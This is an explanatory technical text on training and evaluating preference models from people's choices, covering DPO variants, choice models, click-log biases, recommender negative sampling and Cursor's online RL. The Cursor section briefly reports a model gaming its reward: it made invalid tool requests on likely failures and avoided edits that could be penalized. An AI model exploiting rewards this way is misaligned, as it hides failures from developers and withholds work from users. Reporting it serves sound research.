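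Pictures are much quicker to compare, but people don't look at all of them. *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* (Thomas, Molter and Krajbich, 2021) tracked the eye movements of 49 people as they chose snacks from sets of 9, 16, 25 or 36. Each additional snack lengthened the decision by only 85 milliseconds on average. But it reduced the share of snacks that people looked at by about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly 40 points between the smallest and largest sets.

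Among the snacks they had looked at, people picked one they rated highest 84 percent of the time, whatever the size of the set. So people were no worse at comparing what they saw in larger sets, but they left more of the set unseen. A dataset that records only the pick would list those unseen snacks as rejected alternatives.

People may search even less when all the options are good. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, asked 17 people to choose from 6, 12, 16 or 24 posters. Some sets contained only posters that the person had rated highly, and others only posters they had rated poorly. People looked at 69 percent of the attractive posters and 81 percent of the unattractive ones. As the attractive sets grew, people chose posters they had rated further below the best one available. That gap changed little as the unattractive sets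 grew.

Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because ratings varied more within the attractive sets and a careless pick could fall further below the best option. Still, the finding is a warning for anyone who shows people many answers from a strong language model, because most of the answers will be acceptable and a quick pick will seem good enough. Neither experiment used long texts, so we can't tell from them whether the right number of chatbot answers to show is three, four or six.

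The number of choices each person makes also has a limit. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, cites evidence that answers become noisier and more people drop out as the number of choice sets nears or exceeds 20, perhaps from fatigue. This doesn't necessarily bias the estimates, but it makes them less precise. The first few choices can be noisier too, so the primer suggests starting with practice sets. Community Alignment's annotators had to complete ten training tasks before the main collection, in which they made a median of 67 picks each.

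## Training a language model directly on choices

A developer can train a preference model on people's choices, then train a policy to produce options that the model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the preference model and trains the policy directly on the choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it for pairs in *Direct Preference Optimization*, but the same algebra works for a pick from any number of options.

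In the two-stage method, the policy starts as a copy of an existing language model, called the reference. Training maximizes the policy's average score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting from the reference. For any given scores, a known formula gives the best policy under this trade-off. DPO inverts the formula to find the scores for which a given policy would be best. A response's implied score is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, plus a constant for the prompt. DPO trains the policy to make these implied scores fit people's choices, using the same pairwise logistic loss as a reward model.

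### Putting the ratio into the Luce rule

Let qᵢ be the policy's probability of writing response i divided by the reference's probability of writing it. The one-of-many version then takes four steps:

1. The best policy gives response i the reference's probability times exp(sᵢ/β) / Z. Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt add up to 1. There are far too many possible responses to compute it.
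2. Solving for the score gives sᵢ = β log qᵢ + β log Z.
3. The response's strength, exp(sᵢ), is therefore qᵢ^β × Z^β.
4. In the Luce rule, the factor Z^β appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

What remains contains only quantities that the two language models can compute:

P(pick i) = qᵢ^β / Σⱼ qⱼ^β

The loss is the negative log of this probability for the winner. With two options, it equals the DPO loss. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) call the general version Softmax-DPO in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. They derived it by summing the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every ranking that puts the winner first.

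Suppose the reference gives responses A, B, C and D probabilities of 1, 2, 1 and 4 percent, and the policy gives them 4, 6, 2 and 4 percent. The ratios of policy to reference probability are 4, 3, 2 and 1. With β = 1, the choice model predicts that people pick A 40 percent of the time and D 10 percent, even though the policy is equally likely to write either one. The score depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, so a likely response can still have a low score.

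Z cancels because all the options answer the same prompt. It is one of those constants that can differ between prompts without changing any prediction. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, log ratios can represent any scores that the Luce rule allows, up to such a constant. Z doesn't cancel if the choice set includes "none of these", which has no text and so no ratio. Its score would have to be compared with the full scores of the other options, which include Z.

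At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so every ratio is 1 and every option has the same score. Softmax-DPO and DPO on each winner-loser pair therefore first move the policy in the same direction. The two methods may stay close for a long time if β is small. At β = 0.01, a common setting for chatbots, the log ratios of two responses must differ by 100 before their scores differ by 1.

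### Ratings, several winners and rankings

Several other methods reduce to Softmax-DPO when the data contains only one pick per choice set. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) presents InfoNCA, which takes a rating for every response and converts the ratings into target shares. At a temperature of 1, ratings of 8, 7, 6 and 5 become 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. Training moves the policy's Luce probabilities towards these targets. As the temperature approaches zero, the highest-rated response's share approaches 100 percent, and the loss approaches the loss for a single pick. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets its targets from explicit rewards, and its two-response case closely resembles DPO.

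*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) compares a group of accepted responses with a group of rejected ones. Its method, MPO, maximises the probability that a single Luce pick would fall in the accepted group. If A and B are accepted, that probability is 0.7, while the probability that they are somebody's two favourites is only 0.37 under the Plackett-Luce model. Because the pick only has to be one of the accepted responses, MPO's loss can become small when just one of them is strong.

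*Mult-DPO* (2026) is designed for recommendation data with several chosen and several unchosen items. Computing the exact Plackett-Luce loss for such data requires adding up the probabilities of all possible orders of the chosen items, and ten items have 3.6 million orders. The method instead minimises an upper bound on the loss that is much easier to compute.

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) puts these ideas in a framework called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). A developer picks a model of how people choose, uses the log ratios as its scores and maximises the probability of the data. The data can be pairs, single picks or rankings of the top few options. RCPO with the Luce rule and single picks is the same as Softmax-DPO. Tang and Feng also tried a choice model that doesn't follow the Luce rule.

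### The Mallows model

The Mallows model starts from one central ranking of all the options. A person's own ranking is less probable the further it is from the central one. Most ways of measuring that distance give no simple formula for picks, but Tang and Feng use one that does, called the reverse major index:

P(pick i) = φᵈ / (1 + φ + … + φᴷ⁻¹)

Here d is the number of options in the choice set that the central ranking puts above option i, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how scattered people's preferences are. If φ is 0.5 and the central ranking is A, B, C, D, people pick them 53, 27, 13 and 7 percent of the time.

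This model uses only the order of the options, so it can't represent how much better one is than another. With two options and φ = 0.5, the better one is chosen two thirds of the time, whether the pair is A and B or A and D. The model also violates IIA, because the odds of choosing A over D are eight to one in the full set but two to one when B and C are absent.

Apart from a constant, minus the log of this probability is d times −log φ. Training therefore has to reduce the number of losers that the policy scores above the winner. A count changes in jumps, which gives training no slope to follow, so Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth approximation:

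Mallows loss = −log φ × Σⱼ σ(rⱼ − w)

where w is the winner's score, rⱼ is a loser's score and σ is the logistic function. This loss has its steepest slope when the winner and a loser have equal scores, and it flattens out when either is far ahead. It reacts much less to surprising picks than the pairwise logistic loss does. In the earlier example, where somebody picks an option of strength 1 over eight options of strength 9, the summed pairwise loss raises the winner by 7.2. The Mallows loss raises it by 0.72, before the weight −log φ. This protects the policy against careless clicks, but it also slows the correction of scores that really are wrong.

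One pick per prompt can't show how much people's preferences vary, so the weight has to be estimated from something else. Tang and Feng use the language model's uncertainty about each next word, giving more weight to prompts on which the model is confident. This is a questionable stand-in for agreement among people, because a model can be confident about a question on which people disagree.

### Does a whole choice set beat one pair?

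Chen, Tan and colleagues tested Softmax-DPO on recommendations. A language model read a list of a user's past choices and had to name the next one from a list of candidates. The winner was the item the user chose next, but the losers were drawn at random. The table shows how often the trained model named the right item.

| Training data and loss | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
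|---|---|---|---|
| One loser, DPO | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| Three losers, split into pairs | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
| Three losers, Softmax-DPO | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

The last two rows use the same number of losers, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the loss itself. Softmax-DPO did better on all three datasets, but by less than a percentage point on two of them. The MovieLens percentages match whole numbers out of 95, so the three-point lead there is probably three test cases. On Goodreads, adding losers helped more than changing the loss. On LastFM, accuracy kept rising as the number of losers went from 1 to 15.

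The evidence for Softmax-DPO is less favourable for chatbots. Gupta and colleagues tested a version of MPO with one winner and several losers, which is the same as Softmax-DPO. They trained a Mistral and a Llama model on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt, and scored both models on four measures. The one-winner version did worse than plain DPO on six of the eight comparisons, while MPO with several winners did better than DPO on six.

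Tang and Feng reported a more positive result. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them. DPO trained on the best response against the worst. The single-best version of RCPO trained on the best against the other four, and the top-two version also used which response ranked second.

The researchers then compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two sets of test questions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1-mini judged both sets, and GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard in a repeat of that test. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for model judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

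| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.76 | 24.40 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| DPO, best against worst | 41.24 | 40.24 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top-two ranking | 33.02 | 38.47 | 29.6 | not reported |
| Luce, single best | 41.33 | 48.08 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Luce, top two | 40.12 | 47.69 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
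| Mallows, best against worst | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows, single best | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows, top two | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

The single-best Luce version beat DPO by nearly 8 points on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, but by only 0.09 points when length was controlled, well within the margin of error. The Luce version's raw win rate was about 7 points above its length-controlled rate, while DPO's was 1 point below its own, which suggests that training on the whole set mainly made the answers longer. On Arena-Hard, the Luce version's 3-point lead became a 0.8-point deficit when GPT-5-mini was the judge.

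The experiment also can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data, because DPO was trained on two responses per prompt and the single-best version on five. A run that paired the winner with each of the four losers would have helped separate them. The Mallows loss did about as well with only the best and worst responses as the Luce version did with all five, so changing the shape of the loss seems to matter at least as much as adding losers.

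The ablation on set size, which used only the Mallows loss, points the same way:

| Responses per choice set | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 40.28 | 50.49 | 36.3 |
| 5 | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 |

Tang and Feng conclude that larger sets generally help. But going from two responses to five raised only the raw rate, by 2.5 points, and each of the two raw rates has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Training took 1.5 hours with pairs and 3.5 hours with sets of five.

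Chen, He and colleagues found a somewhat clearer benefit from more responses. They kept each prompt's highest-rated response and varied how many others they included. The average over two benchmarks and both of their methods rose from 81.9 with two responses to 82.4 with three and 83.5 with four. However, their methods used GPT-4's ratings, so each extra response added more information than it would have if the data showed only which response was picked.

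Training on every implied pair did badly in all three chatbot studies. In Tang and Feng's experiment, it scored 8 points below plain DPO on the length-controlled rate. Chen, He and colleagues split four responses into pairs in two ways and compared each with a baseline that used one pair per prompt. The model trained on the best response against each of the others beat the baseline in 58.1 percent of comparisons, and the model trained on all six pairs beat it in 48.1 percent. Gupta and colleagues also found that training on all six pairs did worse than plain DPO on most measures.

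Chen, He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of theoretical guarantees. That can't be the whole explanation, since using all the pairs from a ranking is consistent under the Plackett-Luce model and loses only a little precision. The amount of training is a more likely cause. A top-two ranking of five responses gives seven pairs, and Tang and Feng's run on these pairs took 11.5 hours, against 3.5 for the same rankings kept whole. The same few responses appeared repeatedly, much as they did when OpenAI shuffled its pairs for InstructGPT. None of these studies tested whether less training would have closed the gap.

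In all three chatbot studies, GPT-4 or a reward model made the choices and the highest-rated response always won, so the results give little evidence about noisy human picks. The recommendation study did use people's behaviour, but the items it treated as rejected were ones the users may never have seen. Community Alignment's human picks would allow a better test.

### Why the winner's own probability can fall

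Researchers have often seen DPO make the policy less likely to write the winner, although one would expect training on a pick to do the opposite. Chen, He and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on how the options compare with each other, so it can improve while every option's probability drops.

Suppose the policy starts by writing each of four options with probability 1 percent, and a person picks B. Training lowers B to 0.8 percent and each of the others to 0.1 percent. With β = 1, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.32, although the policy has become less likely to write the preferred answer. The combined probability of the four options falls from 4 percent to 1.1 percent. The other 2.9 points go to responses that nobody judged, which may be better or worse.

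The loss allows the winner's probability to fall during training, but doesn't cause this by itself. If the policy had a separate adjustable parameter for every response, small training steps would always raise the winner's probability. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, and the winner and losers often have many words in common, so lowering the losers' probabilities can also lower the winner's.

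NCA, the second method from Chen, He and colleagues, also looks at each response's own ratio. It treats training as a guessing game: given a single response, decide whether it came from the improved policy or from the reference. For one pick from K options, with sᵢ = β log qᵢ, the loss is

NCA loss = −log σ(s_w) − (1/K) Σᵢ log σ(−sᵢ)

where s_w is the winner's score and the sum includes the winner. The first term raises the winner's probability, and the second lowers the probability of every option. At the start of training, the combined effect is exactly half that of Softmax-DPO. With four options, NCA raises the winner's score by 0.375 and lowers each loser's by 0.125, for a step size of 1.

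The methods differ once the scores have moved. In Softmax-DPO, the upward push on the winner always equals the total downward push on the losers. In the example where B has fallen to 0.8 percent, Softmax-DPO would raise B's score by 0.27 and lower each loser's by 0.09, while NCA would raise B's by 0.44 and lower each loser's by only 0.02. If an option always wins, NCA keeps raising its score until it reaches log K, where K is the number of options. With four options and β = 1, the model then gives that option four times the reference's probability.

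This remedy is less accurate when choice sets differ in quality. If many people choose from A, B, C and D, NCA gives the four answers strengths in the correct ratio of 4:3:2:1. But like the yes/no classifier described earlier, it scores a good answer too low if that answer appears only alongside stronger ones. Softmax-DPO avoids this error by comparing options only within a choice set, but this also lets the winner's probability fall.

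Chen, He and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired answers to reasoning problems. The table shows average scores on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics.

| Model | Before training on pairs | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The probability of the preferred answers fell with DPO and rose with NCA. The researchers suspect this explains the difference in scores, because the preferred answer to a reasoning problem is often the correct one. The explanation is plausible, but NCA also lowers the probability of the rejected answers less than DPO does, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Most of the smaller model's gain came from two tests of simple arithmetic word problems.

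Results were mixed on general instructions, which rarely have one correct answer. Trained on UltraFeedback's ratings, NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, compared with 7.34 for DPO, but it scored slightly lower than DPO on the original AlpacaEval. Chen, He and colleagues suggest NCA for mathematics and coding, and say that DPO may be better for tasks such as summarization and role-play.

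The winners' implied scores can also rise without NCA. In the LastFM recommendations, they kept rising under Softmax-DPO, and more steadily than under DPO with one loser. Song and artist names drawn at random probably share fewer words than four answers to the same question, so lowering the losers' scores has less effect on the winner's.

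## Using logged behaviour: which options were really rejected

Search engines, online shops and code editors keep records of what people click, buy or accept. These logs are much larger than any dataset from hired labelers and cost almost nothing to collect. But a labeler who picks one of four answers is told to read all four, while someone who clicks on a search result may have looked at only two of the ten on the page. A log can show what the person picked and what was on the screen, but not which options they considered, so nobody knows the true choice set.

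### Clicks on results 1, 3 and 7

In 2002, Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, proposed a way to guess which results a searcher had turned down. In the example, a search for "support vector machine" returned ten results, and the user clicked on the first, third and seventh. If the user read the list from the top, they saw result 2 before clicking on 3, and results 2, 4, 5 and 6 before clicking on 7. The clicks therefore imply five comparisons:

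- 3 beats 2
- 7 beats 2, 4, 5 and 6

The rule is that a clicked result beats every unclicked result above it. Counting each of the three clicked results as the winner over all seven unclicked ones would give 21 comparisons, but the rule keeps only five. In the other 16, the unclicked result is further down the page than the clicked one, where the user may not have looked.

The rule can only produce comparisons that go against the displayed order, so reversing the list would satisfy all five comparisons. Suppose a page shows answers A, B, C and D in that order, and 1,000 people read all four before clicking on one. With the usual strengths, A gets 400 clicks, but these produce no comparisons because nothing is above A. B's 300 clicks produce 300 records of B over A. C's 200 clicks produce 200 records each of C over A and C over B, and D's 100 clicks produce 100 records of D over each of the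 others. A model trained on these records will give D, the worst answer, the highest score and A the lowest. As with the faulty splits described earlier, whether a comparison enters the dataset depends on which option won.

### Holding the original order in place

Radlinski and Joachims (2005) dealt with this problem in *Query Chains*, when they trained a search engine for the Cornell University library. Their model scored each page with a weighted sum of features, 28 of which recorded whether the page was in the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to the top 100 of the original ranking. Training could have reversed that ranking by giving these features negative weights, so they required each of these weights to be at least 1.

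The page that originally ranked first has all 28 features, so it starts with at least 28 points, while a page from outside the top 100 starts with none. Other features, which linked particular search words to particular pages, could still move a page up, but only if the clicks supported the move strongly enough. This minimum weight builds in the assumption that the original ranking was reasonable. Joachims's rule can't test that assumption because it discards the clicks that agree with the ranking.

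Radlinski and Joachims also found rejected results by linking searches. Somebody who searches for "Lexis Nexus" and then "Lexis Nexis" is probably looking for the same thing both times, so a page they click after the second search is probably better than the results they passed over after the first. If the first search led to no clicks, the researchers compared the page with that search's top two results. Independent judges agreed with these comparisons 84.5 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (86.4 percent).

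In a live test, the search engine mixed results from two rankings on one page. Users clicked more on results from the trained ranking in 32 percent of about 1,200 searches, and more on results from the original ranking in 20 percent. Compared with a ranking trained without linked searches, the trained ranking got more clicks in 17 percent of searches and fewer in 13 percent. Both trained rankings had the minimum weight, so the test doesn't show how much the minimum weight contributed.

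### Which results people look at

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested the assumption that people read search results from the top by tracking the eyes of 29 students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The table shows how often the students had looked at each result before clicking.

| Result | Before a click on result 1 | Before a click on result 3 | Before a click on result 5 |
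|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 74% | 55% |
| 2 | 57% | 83% | 64% |
| 3 | 30% | 96% | 82% |
| 4 | 17% | 48% | 64% |
| 5 | 9% | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 4% | 9% | 18% |

People mostly did read downwards, and they seldom looked far below the result they clicked. Before clicking on result 1, a student had looked at only about 1.2 of the next five results on average, so treating all five as losers would mostly invent rejections. The rule invents some too, since students who clicked on result 5 had often skipped result 1. (Part of this is measurement error. The eye tracker missed 9 percent of the looks at result 1 that must have come before a click on it.)

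Position also affected choices between results that people had seen. Students looked at the first two results about equally often, but clicked on the first much more often. To find out whether the first result was better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students. In 17 of the swapped searches, independent judges preferred the second result and the student clicked on exactly one of the two. The student chose the first result in 10 of the 17. The researchers call this trust bias, because people seem to rely on the search engine to put the best result first.

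Quality still mattered. When the researchers reversed the whole list, the average position of the clicked result moved from 2.7 to 4.0.

Joachims's rule was fairly accurate. Judges agreed with 81 percent of its comparisons, while two judges agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. They agreed with 84 percent of comparisons between a clicked result and the unclicked one just below it, but always clicking the first result would have scored 62 percent on that test, because Google's order was usually right. With the list reversed, the accuracy of these comparisons fell to 70 percent, while Joachims's rule was still 83 percent accurate.

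A model can still learn to reverse the order of the list from accurate comparisons. The 81 percent figure covers only cases where somebody skipped a result and clicked on a lower one, while the many cases where the higher result was better leave no record.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Another approach keeps all the clicks and corrects for position bias, the tendency of options in prominent places to get more clicks regardless of quality. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) assume that people click on a result only if they look at it and then like it. They also assume that the chance of looking, called the propensity, depends only on the result's position.

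Suppose 1,000 people see the same page. Everyone looks at the first result, and 30 percent of them click on it. Only a quarter look at the fifth, but 60 percent of those who do click on it. The log will show about 300 clicks on the first result and 150 on the fifth, although people who see the fifth like it twice as often. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each click by the chance that the person looked:

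- First result: 300 / 1 = 300
- Fifth result: 150 / 0.25 = 600

The researchers compare each clicked result with all the other candidates and give each comparison that click's weight. In the example, the fifth result gets 600 weighted wins over the first and 300 losses to it. Some of these losses are unfair, since most people who clicked the first result never saw the fifth, but the extra weight on the fifth result's wins makes up for them.

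The correction makes the estimates noisier, because each click on the fifth result counts four times. The standard error of its weighted total is about 45, compared with 15 if everyone had looked, so the uncorrected method can do better when there is little data. A common compromise is to limit the largest weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some bias. In simulations, the correction still helped when the weights were too small, but could do harm when they were too large.

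*Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) derives the weights from the click rate at each position, and they rise from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. But click rates also depend on how good the results at each position are. In the example, dividing 300 clicks by 150 would give the fifth result a weight of 2 instead of 4, making the two results equal after weighting.

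Moving results to different positions separates the two effects. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel ran a search engine for scientific articles, and for a week they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. If a result gets a quarter as many clicks in fifth place as in first, the propensity of fifth place is a quarter that of first. They then trained a ranking on three weeks of ordinary clicks, weighted using these propensities. In a live comparison with a ranking trained on unweighted clicks, it won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102.

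Without any such movement, we may not be able to separate a result's quality from the effect of its position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show that it is enough for some results to appear in both first and second place, others in both second and third, and so on, so that the positions form a connected chain. Similar results in different positions can also be enough if the model scores results by their features. But if the model can't represent people's behaviour accurately, training on a log from a system that always puts certain results on top can make the model's errors worse. They recommend collecting some data with results in random order where possible.

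The best large-scale test, reported in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024), is less encouraging. It used logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, whose full dataset covers more than 1.2 billion searches. Several methods found a strong position bias, and correcting for it improved predictions of clicks. But the correction didn't reliably improve rankings as judged by experts, and the choice of loss and features made a much larger difference. The experts and users may have wanted different results, which could explain why the smaller live test came out better. Still, a developer can't assume that a correction that improves click predictions will also improve rankings.

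### Losers that nobody saw

A recommender system may choose from millions of songs or products, and its log may show only what each person picked. Developers then have to choose which other items to treat as rejected. The simplest way is to draw them uniformly at random from the whole catalogue, but most of these items are so unsuitable that the model learns little from them.

Losers can also come from the batch, the group of examples that the model processes in one training step. Each person's pick serves as a loser for everyone else in the batch. This takes less computation because the model has to process these items anyway, and the items are harder to reject because somebody wanted them. *Examining the Bias of In-Batch Sampling in Similarity Learning with Two-Tower Models* points out that some of these losers are items the person would like, and that popular items appear among the losers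 too often.

The second drawback can reverse a preference. Suppose a hit makes up 10 percent of one listener's plays and an obscure song makes up 1 percent. Across all listeners, the figures are 10 percent and 0.1 percent. If the losers come from the batch, the InfoNCE formula given earlier gives the hit a score of 0 (the log of 10/10) and the obscure song a score of 2.3 (the log of 1/0.1). The model ranks the obscure song higher, although this listener is ten times as likely to play the hit.

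In this case, the sampling correction described earlier subtracts the log of each item's overall share during training. With this correction, the hit leads by 2.3. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019) brought the correction to recommender systems at Google in *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*.

*Correcting the LogQ Correction* (Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the standard formula. The formula treats the winner as if it too had entered the set by chance, but every set includes its winner. The corrected version compares the winner only with the sampled losers and gives less weight to picks the model already predicts well. The researchers tested it on a music-streaming service with over 300 billion recorded interactions. The table shows the share of what users consumed the next day that appeared among each model's top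 recommendations.

| Correction | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.7% | 31.3% |
| Standard | 7.6% | 11.4% | 43.1% |
| Improved | 7.0% | 11.6% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain comes from making some correction. The improved correction helps with long lists, which suits a system that passes 1,000 candidates to a second model, but it does worse than the standard one in the top 10. Results on public data were also mixed. On a video game dataset, the correction raised the share of held-out picks in the top 20 from 9.5 to 17 percent, but drawing losers evenly from the catalogue gave 18.4 percent without correction.

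The correction is also only approximate. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) notes that training with a fixed number of sampled losers will generally settle on different scores from training with the full catalogue, however long it runs. That is a reason to sample many losers. *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (2026) suggests drawing some evenly and some by popularity. It adds that developers can legitimately leave out the correction, for instance to find what is distinctive about a listener, as long as they know this changes what the model learns.

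None of this corrects for exposure. A song may be popular because the service recommended it to everyone, and users can't pick a song they've never heard of. Subtracting the log of popularity corrects for how the developers sampled the rejected songs, but the picked songs still depend on what the old system showed.

The other drawback is false negatives, where an item is recorded as a loser even though the person would have liked it. A false negative does limited harm if the item wins often enough in other records, because the wins and losses then balance. It does more harm to new or obscure items that seldom get the chance to win.

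Debiased contrastive losses are designed to remove the average effect of false negatives. Suppose random items have an average strength of 2, the winner has a strength of 8, and the developer believes the person would like 10 percent of random items. If those liked items are about as strong as the winner, the other items must average (2 − 0.1 × 8) / 0.9, or about 1.33. The loss then uses 1.33 for each loser instead of 2. This method requires a guess at how common false negatives are, and it doesn't identify which losers are false negatives.

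### Products that learn from what users accept

Rejected options are easiest to identify with image generators. Four pictures fit on one screen, so the Discord and Midjourney users described earlier had probably seen the images they passed over. Coding assistants usually show one suggestion at a time, so the user chooses between accepting it and carrying on without it.

The code editor Cursor trains on these decisions. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

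0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The reward for showing nothing plays the part of a "none of these" option with a fixed score. Cursor collects fresh data from each new version, which takes one and a half to two hours per round, because the training method needs decisions about the current model's own suggestions.

The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The acceptance rate rose almost entirely because the model showed fewer unwanted suggestions, which is useful but doesn't show that it got better at writing code.

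A rejection can also be hard to recognise. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore also records a rejection when a programmer stops for longer than that to think or answer the phone.

Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that they could release a new version every five hours. In a test with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.3 percent more often, and users sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. An edit's survival is a better sign of its value than a user's acceptance at first glance, but it still doesn't show how the edit compares with the alternatives.

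Training on Composer's logs also had a problem similar to that of the one-sided click comparisons. The developers had discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. The developers fixed this by including the invalid requests as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The number of edits would have kept falling if the developers hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

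## Checking a trained preference model

Cursor's developers discovered the flaws in their rewards after the model had started to exploit them. Developers can catch many faults earlier by keeping some choices out of training and testing the preference model on those. They should hold out whole prompts, because pairs from the same choice set share a winner. If those pairs are split between training and test, a model that has memorised the winner will get a test score that overstates its accuracy.

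### How often the model names the winner

Top-choice accuracy is the share of held-out choice sets in which the option the person picked has the highest score. Random guessing gets 1/K on a set of K options, or 25 percent with four. If the sets differ in size, the random baseline is the average of 1/K across sets. At 45 percent accuracy on 1,000 choices, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between models can easily be luck.

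It also helps to know how accurately a second person predicts the picks, though a model can score higher. A person tends to name their own favourite, while a model that has learned from many people's picks can name the most popular option every time. In the example with A, B, C and D, this raises accuracy from 30 to 40 percent. The model trained on the Discord picks narrowly beat a person, and it may have done so this way, without judging any single image better.

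A model that picks the winner in 45 percent of sets of four may be better or worse than one that picks it in 65 percent of pairs. We can compare them by splitting each set of four into its three winner-loser pairs. The first model gets all three pairs right in the 45 percent of sets where it picks the winner. In the other 55 percent, it gets two, one or none right, depending on whether it ranks the winner second, third or last. Its accuracy on pairs could therefore be anywhere from 45 percent to 45 + 55 × 2/3, or 82 percent. It is 63 percent if the misses are spread evenly over the three lower places, and 69 percent if 50 percent of them put the winner second, 30 percent third and 20 percent last.

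The chance correction used earlier for labelers' agreement gives only a rough answer. It turns 45 percent on sets of four into 0.27 and 65 percent on pairs into 0.30. But a model with exactly the right scores for A, B, C and D gets 40 percent on sets of four and 67 percent on the pairs from the same picks. The correction turns these into 0.20 and 0.33, so the same model still looks much better on pairs.

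The number of options can change which of two models scores higher. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on long reports written by AI research systems. GPT-4.1 chose the better of two reports 91.9 percent of the time, more than any other model, but found the best of three only 60.1 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.9 percent on pairs and 91.3 percent on sets of three. The two tests used different groupings of reports, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a third option, but they show that a good result on pairs doesn't guarantee one on larger sets.

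### Whether the predicted chances are right

Accuracy depends only on which option scores highest, so developers test the predicted probabilities by computing the average softmax loss on the held-out choices. A model that gives every option in a set of K the same chance has a loss of log K, which is 1.386 for sets of four. The table shows the effect of multiplying the correct scores for A, B, C and D by two or three.

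| Scores | Predicted chances of A, B, C and D | Top-choice accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 25, 25, 25, 25% | 25% | 1.386 |
| True scores | 40, 30, 20, 10% | 40% | 1.280 |
| Doubled | 53, 30, 13, 3% | 40% | 1.356 |
| Tripled | 64, 27, 8, 1% | 40% | 1.537 |

The tripled scores rank the chosen option first as often as the true scores do, but their loss is worse than that of a model that gives every option the same probability. Even the true scores don't improve much on guessing, because the choices are so noisy. Judging whether a loss of 1.28 is good or bad therefore requires some idea of how consistently people choose.

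A calibration check shows where the predictions go wrong. Developers group the options by predicted chance and count how often people picked them. If the model gave each option in a group about a 64 percent chance, people should have picked about 64 percent of them. With the tripled scores, they would have picked 40 percent. Developers usually fix this by dividing all the scores by one number, here three, chosen to minimise the loss on a separate set of held-out choices. This doesn't change the order of the options, so it can't improve accuracy, but it still matters because a policy trained on the scores depends on their scale.

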